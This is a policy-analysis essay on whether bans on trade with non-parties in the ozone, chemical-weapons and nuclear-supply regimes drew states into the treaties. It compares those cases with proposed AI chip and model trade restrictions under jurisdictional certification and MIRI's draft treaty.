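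Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person also got ten extra years to comply. Their first limit on CFCs, a freeze, was not due until 1999. Between 1986 and 1994, China and India increased their consumption of the original CFCs and halons without breaking any rule. China's consumption nearly doubled, from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes, and India's nearly tripled, from 2,390 to 7,000 tonnes. These figures are weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer.

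The grace period and the fund made C, the cost of joining in the previous section's inequality, very small for years, so even a weak ban could have been enough to bring states in. An AI treaty could pay holdouts to set up regulators, but it could hardly allow them ten years of unlicensed frontier development, because the danger it was meant to prevent could arise during that time.

The payments also led some countries to quickly build capacity to make the chemicals so that they could claim more compensation for closing it.

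The OECD credits both the fund and the trade ban. In its account, the fund brought in China and India, which left the countries still outside the treaty with much smaller markets to buy from and sell to. The trade ban then made joining the better choice for nearly all of them. This tipping-point explanation fits the dates, but the London meeting tightened the export ban and agreed on the fund at the same time, so we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed.

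### What the statistical studies found

If the ban worked through trade, a government should have been more likely to ratify once its main trading partners had, because those partners would be the ones cutting it off. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested for this in *Why Cooperate?* with a correlated probit model, which treats ratification as a yes-or-no choice and allows one country's choice to depend on others'. They found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. They also rejected free riding as the reason some countries did not ratify, and concluded that most acted without regard to what others did.

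This is the most direct statistical evidence against the idea that the ban created a bandwagon, but it is a limited test of Article 4. A country's largest trading partner is not necessarily the one that sells it CFCs or buys its refrigerators. And if every government knew by 1990 that the United States, Europe and Japan were in the treaty, they all faced the threat at once, which would leave few differences between countries for a statistical model to detect.

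Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, uses ratification dates to estimate whether one country's accession made others hurry or wait. In his model, governments decide in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. He also runs simulations to explore possible causes of this interaction. This approach suits the question better, because a trade ban should speed up accessions as membership grows. But an acceleration alone wouldn't show that the ban caused it, since substitutes that became cheaper as more countries adopted them could produce the same pattern.

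In an older study, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch examine whether the treaty changed behaviour in its first years. They find that the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s are what one would expect from countries acting separately in their own interest. National income and two measures of public preferences explain most of the variation between countries. Because these cuts came before the import ban began, the finding is better evidence of why the founders signed than of why other countries followed.

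### Other reasons the treaty succeeded

The protocol's founders had unusually strong reasons to act. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that cutting ozone-depleting emissions was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. The country had already banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. A government in that position doesn't need a trade ban to make it join, and it has good reason to threaten others with one.

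Use of the chemicals was also concentrated. The OECD gives 1986 consumption figures for twenty countries and regions, totalling about 1.15 million tonnes. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia accounted for roughly 85% of this. Most of the world market was therefore inside the treaty when the import ban started, and a small exporting country that stayed out had few other places to sell.

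Industry also helped. The OECD reports that DuPont, the major American producer, said in October 1986 that manufacturers could, with the right incentives, sell large quantities of substitutes for the main CFCs within five years. Inside Climate News reports in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that by the late 1980s DuPont's CFC patents had expired and the chemicals no longer earned it large profits, whereas replacements might. DeSombre adds that American companies expected strict domestic rules and preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors too. Rabe (2026), in *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, argues that firms with patents on newer chemicals saw a strategic advantage in combining trade restrictions with subsidies, because this would spread their products around the world.

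It is disputed whether these substitutes count as a rival explanation. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) challenges the common story that they were readily available in 1987. It tracks how often scientific articles and American patents mention fourteen molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and finds that the protocol increased research on alternatives.

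Industry forecasts also changed quickly after the treaty. In 1989 DuPont estimated that methods using no fluorocarbons, such as cleaning circuit boards with water, would replace 32% of CFC use by 2000. Four years later its estimate was 49%. If Dugoua is right, the treaty made joining cheaper, and the ban may have contributed by promising a larger market for the replacements. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a chip company that loses sales to a state outside the treaty has no treaty-approved product to sell there instead.

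### Leakage and smuggling

Article 4 seems to have worked well at keeping producers from moving abroad. The OECD found very few documented cases of companies relocating CFC production to escape the treaty. It attributes this partly to the ban and partly to the other factors that widened membership, since a plant in a non-party could not legally sell to the large markets.

CFC smuggling was a serious problem, reaching an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year by 1997, roughly as much as Japan's recorded consumption in 1994. Owners of old air conditioners and refrigerators in rich countries still needed CFCs to service them, and black-market CFCs cost less than the alternatives.

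Smugglers could disguise illegal CFCs as legal trade. Developing countries could still make and buy CFCs, rich countries could still export limited amounts to them, and the treaty did not restrict recycled CFCs. A smuggler could label new CFCs as recycled, or declare that a cargo was only passing through a country and then sell it there.

A ban on trade with non-parties could do little about this, because much of the supply came from parties to the treaty. Russia, a large producer, was failing to meet its obligations in 1996. The parties recommended international aid to help it close its factories, rather than treating it as a non-party. In 1997 they adopted an amendment barring any party that kept producing a chemical after its deadline from exporting used or recycled stocks of it. They also agreed to require licences for all imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, but rejected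 a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system.

The Montreal parties were unwilling to use the trade ban against members that broke the rules, as Trager and colleagues propose doing for AI. Victor thinks this was partly because the treaty's commitments were strict, and governments unsure whether they could comply did not want a harsh procedure that might be used against them. Withholding money was easier, and the threat to cut off Multilateral Fund aid to Mauritania, which had not reported its data, got results almost immediately.

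### The Kigali Amendment

In 2016 the parties applied the same design to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many manufacturers had adopted in place of CFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment, in force since 2019, requires countries to reduce their use of HFCs and adds the gases to Article 4. From 1 January 2033, parties will have to ban HFC imports from and exports to any state that has not accepted the HFC controls, even if that state belongs to the rest of the protocol. The ban also required at least seventy countries to ratify the amendment, a number passed long ago.

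The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* estimates Kigali's early effect by comparing participating states' emissions with a weighted average of non-participants' emissions, a method known as synthetic control. HFC emissions fell sharply among Kigali's participants. Using the same method, the paper detected no effect from the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement. It attributes the difference to Kigali's ability to deny benefits to non-participants.

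The trade ban on HFCs had not begun, so it could have influenced these results only as a distant threat. The Multilateral Fund and an industry already selling replacements are at least as plausible an explanation.

The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022, after the Senate voted 69 to 27 for it. Business groups supported ratification partly to protect their access to export markets, and the approaching trade ban strengthened that argument somewhat. But Congress had already passed a law in 2020 ordering an 85% cut in HFCs, so ratification required almost nothing new of American companies and there was very little resistance for the ban to overcome. The United States might likewise join an AI licensing treaty if Congress had first adopted licensing for its own reasons, but the Kigali vote is not evidence that a trade ban could make Congress adopt it.

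China, India, Russia, Japan and the European Union had ratified the Kigali Amendment by the end of 2022, and membership passed 150 by 2024. None of the largest HFC producers is still outside in 2026, so the remaining countries will have few legal sources of HFCs once the ban on trade with non-parties starts in 2033. If many of them join in the last years before then, that will be better evidence for the ban than the Montreal Protocol's original ratification record, because aid and substitutes have been available to them throughout.

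## What did refusing chemicals and nuclear material to outsiders achieve?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons, requires its parties to destroy any they hold, and forbids them to trade certain chemicals with non-parties. Unlike Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which covered goods that most of the world used, this trade ban mostly covers goods that few people buy, because its main purpose is to keep the ingredients of weapons away from governments that might use them. The rules on nuclear supplies have the same purpose. As a by-product, both sets of rules put some pressure on states to join a treaty, but there is little sign that this pressure has persuaded a government determined to keep its weapons.

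### The three schedules

Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have ordinary uses. Textile makers use thiodiglycol in dyeing, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. The convention therefore puts the chemicals of greatest concern on three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar set out the rule for each list in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Both work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty.

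| List | Examples | Ordinary trade | Rule for non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Almost none | No transfers |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, a flame retardant called DMMP | Modest | No transfers since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene (for plastics), triethanolamine (for cosmetics and cement) | Large | The buyer's government must certify the use |

A state outside the treaty loses almost nothing under the Schedule 1 trade ban, because parties are restricted almost as tightly. A party may send these chemicals to another party only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective work, and the recipient may not pass them on. No country may hold more than a tonne in total for these purposes, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer.

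Under the Schedule 2 ban, a non-party can neither buy these chemicals from parties nor sell to them. For the convention's first three years, parties could still sell to non-parties that certified how they would use the chemicals, which gave governments time to join before they lost any trade. The ban does not cover consumer goods in retail packaging, or products with low concentrations, up to 1% for the toxic chemicals on the list and 10% for the ingredients used to make other toxic chemicals. Customs officers therefore don't have to look for traces in finished goods, which the ozone treaty's experts could not find a way to do.

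Unlike the ozone treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention makes no exception for non-parties that follow its rules. A non-party that had never owned a chemical weapon and opened every factory to inspectors still could not buy Schedule 2 chemicals from a party. Taiwan cannot join the convention, so it has no way to escape the ban.

For sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to outsiders, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the seller's government to obtain an end-use certificate from the buyer's government. The certificate must name the end users, list the types, quantities and uses of the chemicals, and promise that no one will resell them or use them for weapons. Exporters do not need one for retail goods or for products containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical.

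The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on trade with non-parties get milder as the trade gets larger. Almost all the commercial pressure on a non-party comes from Schedule 2, which by definition contains chemicals that industry does not make in large quantities for peaceful uses. In contrast, the AI chips that matter most for training frontier models are also among the most heavily traded. A ban on them would cost a non-party far more than the chemical ban does, and would cost exporters more too.

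### Why Schedule 3 sales never became illegal

The convention's annex left room for a stricter rule by requiring the parties to consider, five years after the treaty took effect, whether they needed other measures on Schedule 3 sales to non-parties. In 2001 the parties asked the Executive Council, a smaller body of 41 states, to study the question and report within a year (OPCW, *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party*, 2001).

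The council had not settled the question by the convention's first review conference in 2003. According to the OPCW report of that meeting, the parties decided that every government should first apply the certificate rule properly, which would help the parties weigh the security benefits of stricter measures against the economic consequences and the effect on membership. They asked the council for a recommendation by the next annual session. The council adopted a decision on the subject in 2006, but the OPCW report of the 2013 review conference still lists the matter as under consideration.

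These reports do not explain the delay, but the likely reasons are fairly clear. Parties sell Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk for plastics, cosmetics and cement, so a ban would have cost their exporters much more than the Schedule 2 ban did. The certificates already offered some protection against misuse, so by Barrett's argument about credible threats, a full ban would have added only a little security in return for many lost sales. The parties also preferred to decide by consensus, which let a few reluctant exporters delay a decision. The case for a ban also weakened with each state that joined. Only eight states were still outside by the 2013 conference, and several of them bought few chemicals of any kind.

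### How the United States applies the rules

The convention binds governments, which then have to stop their own companies from trading. The United States does this through export licences. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC or Convention)* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, an American company needs a licence to send a Schedule 1 chemical anywhere, even to Britain or Canada. It also needs one to send a Schedule 2 chemical to a non-party, and the Commerce Department will generally refuse that application.

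A company selling a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-party must first get a certificate from the importing government. Without one it needs a licence, which the department will generally refuse. A single certificate can cover many shipments up to a stated total, and the company must send the department a copy within seven days of exporting, under eCFR's *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements*.

The American rules also apply to some resales abroad. A buyer in one non-party that wants to send an American Schedule 3 chemical on to another non-party needs a US licence, which is usually refused. A buyer in a party state does not need one under the chemical weapons rules, presumably because its own government should ask for a certificate. The arrangement therefore relies on every party to enforce the rules.

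Rautenbach and Kumar report that in July 2022 only 122 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had laws covering all the basic measures it requires. Another 36 had partial laws, and 35 had not reported any. A government without such a law may be unable to punish a local trader who sells to a non-party. The OPCW also finds that the exports one party declares often do not match the imports another declares, partly because traders and customs officers do not know the rules. The parties did not agree on what "import" and "export" meant in these declarations until 2008. Such gaps would matter less for AI chips, which few countries make, but they could still matter in countries that smugglers route chips through.

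*United States of America Implementation of Transfers Regime under Article VI*, a Commerce Department presentation by O'Donnell from about 2004, describes some of the enforcement work. The department had collected more than 200 certificates and was checking the quantities that companies exported against them. It had referred ten companies to the enforcement authorities for possible penalties. The number of certificates doesn't show how large the trade was, because each could cover several shipments.

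The presentation also points out that the convention's transfer rules don't require licences for manufacturing equipment, software or technical data. The United States partly filled this gap on its own by controlling exports to non-parties of the technology for making phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and two other chemicals, but it exempts Israel and Taiwan. The exemption is sensible, since both governments are friendly and Washington does not expect them to misuse the technology, but it also reduces what Israel, which could join the convention, loses by staying out.

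An exporting government must also keep track of who has joined. The American list of parties in force in August 2026 dates from June 2016 and omits Palestine, which joined in 2018 and which the United States does not recognise as a state. American exporters must therefore treat Palestine as a non-party, although it has accepted every obligation in the convention.

### The American ratification debate

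The ban's effect on a major economy is easiest to see in the United States, which signed the convention in 1993 but had not ratified it four years later. Hungary provided the last of the 65 required ratifications in October 1996. This set a deadline, because the convention would take effect 180 days later with or without the United States.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main lobby, supported the treaty and warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. That was about 1% of the country's roughly $60 billion in annual chemical exports, and opponents of the treaty called even this figure exaggerated. The Senate approved ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

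The lost sales probably mattered less than the industry's support. Opponents argued that international inspections would burden American companies and expose their trade secrets, but that argument was harder to maintain when the companies' own association wanted the treaty. Most of the debate, however, concerned security, including whether inspectors could detect cheating and whether membership would help countries such as Iran obtain chemical technology. The Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, announced his support only after President Clinton promised in writing to withdraw from the convention if other parties used it in ways that endangered the United States.

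Supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention also pointed out that a non-party would have no seat on the Executive Council and no inspectors at the OPCW. The parties lose nothing by excluding a holdout in this way, so it has no reason to doubt that they will. An AI treaty could likewise let only its members set the licensing standards and staff the agency that checks compliance.

### What brought other states in

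When the Schedule 2 ban began at the end of April 2000, the convention had 135 parties. Six of them, including Malaysia, Colombia and Kazakhstan, had ratified or acceded since the middle of February, compared with eight in the whole of 1999. A deadline would produce this kind of rush, but six is a small number, and one of the six was Eritrea, which had almost no chemical industry.

Nearly sixty states were still outside the convention. Most were small countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific that hardly traded scheduled chemicals and had few officials to prepare the necessary laws. Thailand, Lebanon, Angola and Myanmar were also absent. So were six states that other governments suspected of having chemical weapons or the means to make them: Egypt, Iraq, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Syria.

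Membership grew slowly at first and stood at 151 in May 2003, according to the OPCW's *First CWC Review Conference Reaffirms Global Chemical Weapons Ban* (2003). The review conference that month asked for a plan to recruit the remaining states. According to Spence's *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*, the plan was also meant to help governments that were ready to join prepare to do so. The Executive Council adopted it in October. The European Union later helped pay for such work, and the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/259* (2015) lists encouraging non-parties to join among the aims of its funding for the OPCW.

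Seven states joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2001 and 2002, and 27 joined in the next three years. The trade ban did not change in that time, so it cannot explain the increase. Practical help and steady diplomacy are better explanations for the small states. In April 2004 the Security Council also passed Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to control exports of materials for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Governments then had to write much of the law the convention requires whether or not they joined, so they gave up less by joining.

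OPCW staff take a more favourable view of the ban. Rautenbach and Kumar write that the convention's trade measures have effectively contributed to universal membership, but they give no evidence that any state joined because of them. The parties had used almost the same words in the preamble to their 2001 decision on Schedule 3, when the Schedule 2 ban was only a year old. The claim seems to have started as a reason for having trade measures and later been repeated as a finding about their effect.

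The states with weapons programmes joined for reasons much larger than access to chemicals. Libya joined in early 2004, weeks after it had agreed with the United States and Britain to give up its banned weapons. In return it hoped for an end to sanctions that affected its whole economy, including its oil industry. Iraq joined in 2009 under a government that came to power after the American-led invasion. The OPCW had already begun to involve Iraq before then, and its *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2007) describes an invitation to attend a council session as an observer.

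Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American airstrikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, as the Daily Journal recounts. The Schedule 2 trade ban had by then applied to it for thirteen years. OPCW investigators later found evidence that Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly after joining, which the government denied.

In November 2023 the parties voted by 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, to restrict transfers to Syria of certain chemical ingredients, manufacturing equipment and related technology. They did so because, according to the OPCW (2023) announcement, Syria continued to possess and use chemical weapons and had failed to declare them fully. If Syria had stayed outside the convention, the ban on Schedule 2 chemicals would have applied automatically. As a member in breach, it faced no collective trade measure under the convention for ten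 years, although the United States and the European Union had their own sanctions. A government could therefore escape the convention's ban by joining and cheating. Barrett claims that a threat strong enough to deter staying out will also deter cheating. This depends on parties applying the threat to both, and the parties to this treaty applied it to a cheating member only late and by vote.

### Why the last four stay out

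In 2023 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties, and the four states outside it were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt has long refused to join as long as Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel signed the chemical convention in 1993 but never ratified it, citing the threat from hostile neighbours. South Korea estimates that North Korea has thousands of tonnes of chemical agents. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and soon fell into civil war, and it seems to have stayed out because it had more urgent problems rather than because it objected to the treaty.

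The inequality from the free-rider discussion, s(1 − r)V > C, helps explain why trade pressure hasn't persuaded Egypt and Israel to join. Almost every supplier in the world now belongs to the convention, so s is close to 1 and can't rise much further. The loss from staying out can't exceed V, the value of the restricted goods, and V is small because those goods are a few kinds of flame retardant and dyeing chemical. For Egypt and Israel, C includes giving up a bargaining position or a possible deterrent in a region where several governments have used chemical weapons, and that outweighs the value of the goods.

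Israel also has an advanced chemical industry that can make many of these products, which raises r. It can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals, the most heavily traded ones, if it certifies their use, and American regulations name the Israeli office that issues the certificates. North Korea is already under such broad UN sanctions that the convention's ban adds almost nothing. An AI treaty that included nearly every supplier could also fail to bring in a government that saw frontier AI as essential to its security, although the goods the treaty withheld would be worth far more.

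### The complaint about the Australia Group

A state that joined the convention escaped the non-party ban but could still face other restrictions on the same chemicals. The Australia Group, an informal body of exporting countries, began meeting in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran with ingredients bought partly from Western companies. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, agree on a common list of chemicals, equipment and biological materials, and each licenses their export under its own laws. The list includes items outside the convention's schedules, and members control sales to most parties as well as to non-parties.

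Iran has complained about this for decades, and Cuba, Pakistan, China and India have made similar criticisms. They point to Article XI of the convention, which bars parties from keeping restrictions among themselves that would impede trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. In their view, a country that has accepted inspections and given up chemical weapons has already earned open trade. Members of the group reply that their licensing seldom stops a legitimate sale, and that the convention also forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons. A government that sold precursors to a party it suspected of cheating could break that rule.

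In 1992, while negotiators were finishing the convention, the group's members promised to review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied. They relaxed some controls, but the group and its list remain. The two systems overlap in the American regulations. An exporter needs no licence under the convention to send Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals to a party, but may need one under separate rules for chemical and biological weapons. The 2013 review conference repeated that parties must not use the convention as grounds for measures it does not permit, so both sides could still claim to be complying with the convention.

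This dispute also reached the American ratification debate. One of the Senate's conditions for approval was that the president certify that the convention would not weaken the Australia Group. The assurance helped win over sceptical senators, but it also showed countries like Iran that joining would not give them equal access to chemicals.

It is hard to find a state that stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention because exporters kept restricting sales to some members. Iran joined in 1997 and kept complaining as a member, while India joined the Australia Group of exporters in 2018. But because exporters still treated some members as suspects, membership was worth less to the states whose membership mattered most. The AI licensing plan by Trager and colleagues has the same weakness, since certification might not be enough to secure a supply of chips. The parties to the chemical convention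 never solved this problem.

### Nuclear supplies and the exemption for India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and requires all other members to go without. Those other members must accept safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, on all their nuclear material. The treaty allows nuclear trade with non-parties, but Article III forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making or processing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved comes under safeguards.

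For two decades this condition gave non-parties easier terms than members. A member had to open its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, while a non-party could buy a reactor, accept inspections of only that reactor and its fuel, and run another plant without inspections, secretly or openly. The supply rules were meant to stop the spread of weapons, but they gave states no reason to join the treaty and a small reason to stay out.

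India exposed another weakness in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group's members agreed to sign new supply contracts only with states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. A buyer without nuclear weapons then faced the same inspections whether or not it belonged to the treaty.

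This removed the advantage of staying out, and several holdouts soon joined, including Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The rule may have helped, but those two countries had agreed to open all their facilities to inspection in 1991, before the group adopted the rule. Both had returned to civilian government and were ending a long rivalry. Germany, which had sold reactors to Brazil, had announced in 1990 that it would demand full safeguards for new contracts, so Brazil already had reason to expect the wider rule.

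India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty recognises only the original five nuclear powers, so they would have had to give up their nuclear weapons. India instead built its own reactors and fuel plants at considerable cost. By 2008 it was so short of uranium that its reactors were running at about half capacity. The supply ban therefore did real damage, but India's government still did not consider joining.

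On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, instead exempted India from the 1992 condition. The United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had resisted the exemption. India had promised to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, continue its voluntary halt on nuclear tests and follow the group's export rules. It kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors.

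As its supporters argued, the exemption brought more of India's programme under inspection than decades of exclusion had. But the ozone treaty's compliance exception allows trade with a non-party only if it obeys the same controls as members, whereas India received the main commercial benefit of membership without accepting the central duty. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa had given up their weapons, or their freedom to build them, for the same access.

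Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. China sold it more reactors anyway, and argued that an agreement made before China joined the suppliers' group in 2004 allowed the sales. The other members objected but took no action against China.

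## How would a ban on AI chips and models be written?

The chemical and nuclear rules had gaps that caused trouble later, and anyone who writes an AI ban will have to deal with similar problems in the text.

Most proposals for an AI treaty give trade with non-parties a sentence or two. The two that cover it in much more detail are the 2023 design by Trager and colleagues and a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

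### Certifying whole jurisdictions

Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, members' trade rules would refer to the certificate that the IAIO issues once a jurisdiction has written the three licences into its law and can enforce them. An official handling a shipment of chips could check the destination against a list without first investigating the buyer's models.

Trade would therefore depend on a certificate, not on ratification. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024), a presentation by one of the plan's co-authors, describes the absence of a treaty as an advantage. A government could earn a certificate even if its parliament refused to ratify anything. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips but cannot join UN treaties, could in principle earn one too. The drawback is that a state with no treaty obligation could drop its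 rules and lose only its certificate.

Trager and colleagues describe the import ban in more than one way, and how much trade it stopped would depend on the wording. In one version, members admit AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain holds a certificate. In another, any AI that helped to develop a product must have been trained in a certified jurisdiction. If a carmaker's engineers used a design model trained in an uncertified country, the second version would keep the car out, but the first would let it in because a car isn't an AI product. The first version could also exclude an AI app made in a certified country if workers in an uncertified one had labelled its training data.

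Importers would need proof of where the AI came from. Trager and colleagues point to timber, where auditors follow certified wood from the forest to the shop and every company that handles it needs its own certificate. Such audits suit goods that look the same whatever their origin, as digital goods often do. Developers can mark files to show their source, but customs officers would still struggle to tell whether a product was made with AI. The same problem defeated the Montreal parties' rule for goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The import ban would probably work better if it covered only AI services and products sold with a model inside.

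The export ban covers specialised chips and other AI inputs, AI models, and finished AI products. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls will have to develop further. They also consider making exports conditional on inspections of individual firms by the IAIO or a leading state. They warn that this would be controversial because it would impose outside rules within a state's territory, and that it could make certification less desirable.

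Harack divides the plan into a basic and a strong version. In the basic version, each participating country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified places. In the strong version, no country can get a certificate until it has put the restrictions into its own law. Trager and colleagues would allow some lead time. Because the strong version makes the ban automatic, the political effort is needed to lift the ban rather than to impose it.

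Trager and colleagues expect the strong version to need more political will at the start. They warn that if a key market left, other members might fall back to the basic version one after another, and the agreement might not survive. A compulsory export ban would barely affect most members, because few countries export advanced chips, but trading hubs would have to police resales. A compulsory import ban would affect every member that buys AI services from uncertified places. Drafters could make the export ban compulsory and let each member decide whether to ban imports. That would keep most of the pressure on a state that needs chips.

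### The aviation and money-laundering models

Trager and colleagues borrow the idea of certifying jurisdictions partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot punish anyone. National regulators enforce the international standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of them, it can prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

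As evidence that this works, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft, radar and pilot training could explain much of the fall. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an aircraft has to land at an airport that the enforcing government controls, and it is clear which country licensed the airline. A foreign AI model can reach users over the internet without passing through a similar checkpoint.

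The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, puts pressure on states through banks. Its evaluators check whether a country's laws meet its forty recommendations and achieve eleven practical outcomes. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public grey list or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. Foreign banks then treat business with those countries as riskier, and firms there may pay more for finance or lose access to it.

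According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with the FATF's forty recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is weak evidence that blacklisting changes laws, because the figures include many countries that the FATF never listed and don't separate the effect of the lists from that of evaluations or technical help. Trager and colleagues add that trends in money laundering, and therefore the FATF's effectiveness, are hard to assess.

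The FATF's first blacklist is more direct evidence. It named 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, including Russia, Israel and small offshore centres. All of them had come off the list by the end of 2006, after passing new laws or tightening old ones. North Korea and Iran, which already faced heavy sanctions, remained on a later blacklist in 2025. Listing therefore seems able to make states that depend on foreign banks change their laws, but a state can pass a law to get off a list and then enforce it poorly. An AI certifier would therefore need to check that the laws work as well as that they exist, as the FATF does.

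A chip ban would also be harder to enforce than an FATF blacklist. A bank that drops customers in a blacklisted country usually loses little business and protects itself from fines, while a chip company that refuses a customer gives up a profitable sale. Governments would therefore have to watch their exporters much more closely.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI's clauses are stricter and more precise. They appear in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book that argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. A new agency would track AI chips from the factory to the data centre, and parties would need its authorisation to sell or transfer them. The agency's default decision would depend on the goods and the buyer.

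| Goods | Sale between parties | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Decision on the risk that the buyer diverts it or leaves the treaty | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with the agency's authorisation |

Under a presumption of denial, the agency refuses unless there is a good reason to approve. This is less strict than the Montreal ban, which allowed no discretion outside the compliance exception, and it would let the agency approve a scanner for a hospital without a treaty amendment. It would also give exporters a reason to lobby the agency.

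The clause on "other advanced chips" may be the most powerful in the draft. It covers any chip made with 28-nanometre technology, introduced around 2011, or anything finer. A non-party would need authorisation to buy the kind of processors found in almost every modern phone and laptop, so it would lose far more than under a ban on AI chips alone. The clause would also directly affect industries outside AI. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that monitoring AI chip production would have little effect on other industries, because AI chips are easy to tell apart by their memory and specialised circuits, but that argument doesn't extend to restrictions on other chips. These restrictions would also cost the parties' exporters a great deal, which makes it harder to believe that the parties would enforce them for long.

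MIRI treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips because it lasts longer. If Anyone Builds It argues that AI chips stay useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can make new ones for many years. The worst case would be a country that joined, built its own supply chain with the parties' help and then withdrew. Because of this caution, membership does not guarantee access to equipment, so a state that wants its own chip industry would gain less by joining.

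Under the draft, non-parties could still rent AI chips in data centres on the parties' territory. The agency would already be monitoring those chips, so it could stop foreign customers from using them for forbidden training. If Anyone Builds It mentions that parties could also cut non-parties off from rented chips and from AI models offered as online services. Leaving the rental market open stops leakage at a lower cost to the parties, but it reduces the pressure to join. A bank in a non-party could rent the chips it was unable to buy, which raises r, the share of the lost goods that a state can replace. A holdout that rented chips would still depend on the parties, who could cut it off later.

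MIRI's limits on training are also much tighter than a licensing treaty would need. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the agency could refuse or pause them. Trager and colleagues would only require a licence at 10²⁴ FLOP, their example threshold.

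*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's fuller report (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could legally repeat that run under MIRI's treaty. A country with frontier developers could keep them under a licensing treaty, but under MIRI's it would have to stop their main work. Joining would mean giving up much more, so the trade clauses would have to be a stronger incentive.

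Besides restricting trade, MIRI's draft treaty lets parties respond to the development of superintelligence anywhere with sabotage or military force, as a last resort. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the ability to make and own chips without facing such a response as an incentive to join. A licensing treaty that copied only MIRI's trade clauses would therefore put less pressure on a holdout than MIRI's treaty would.

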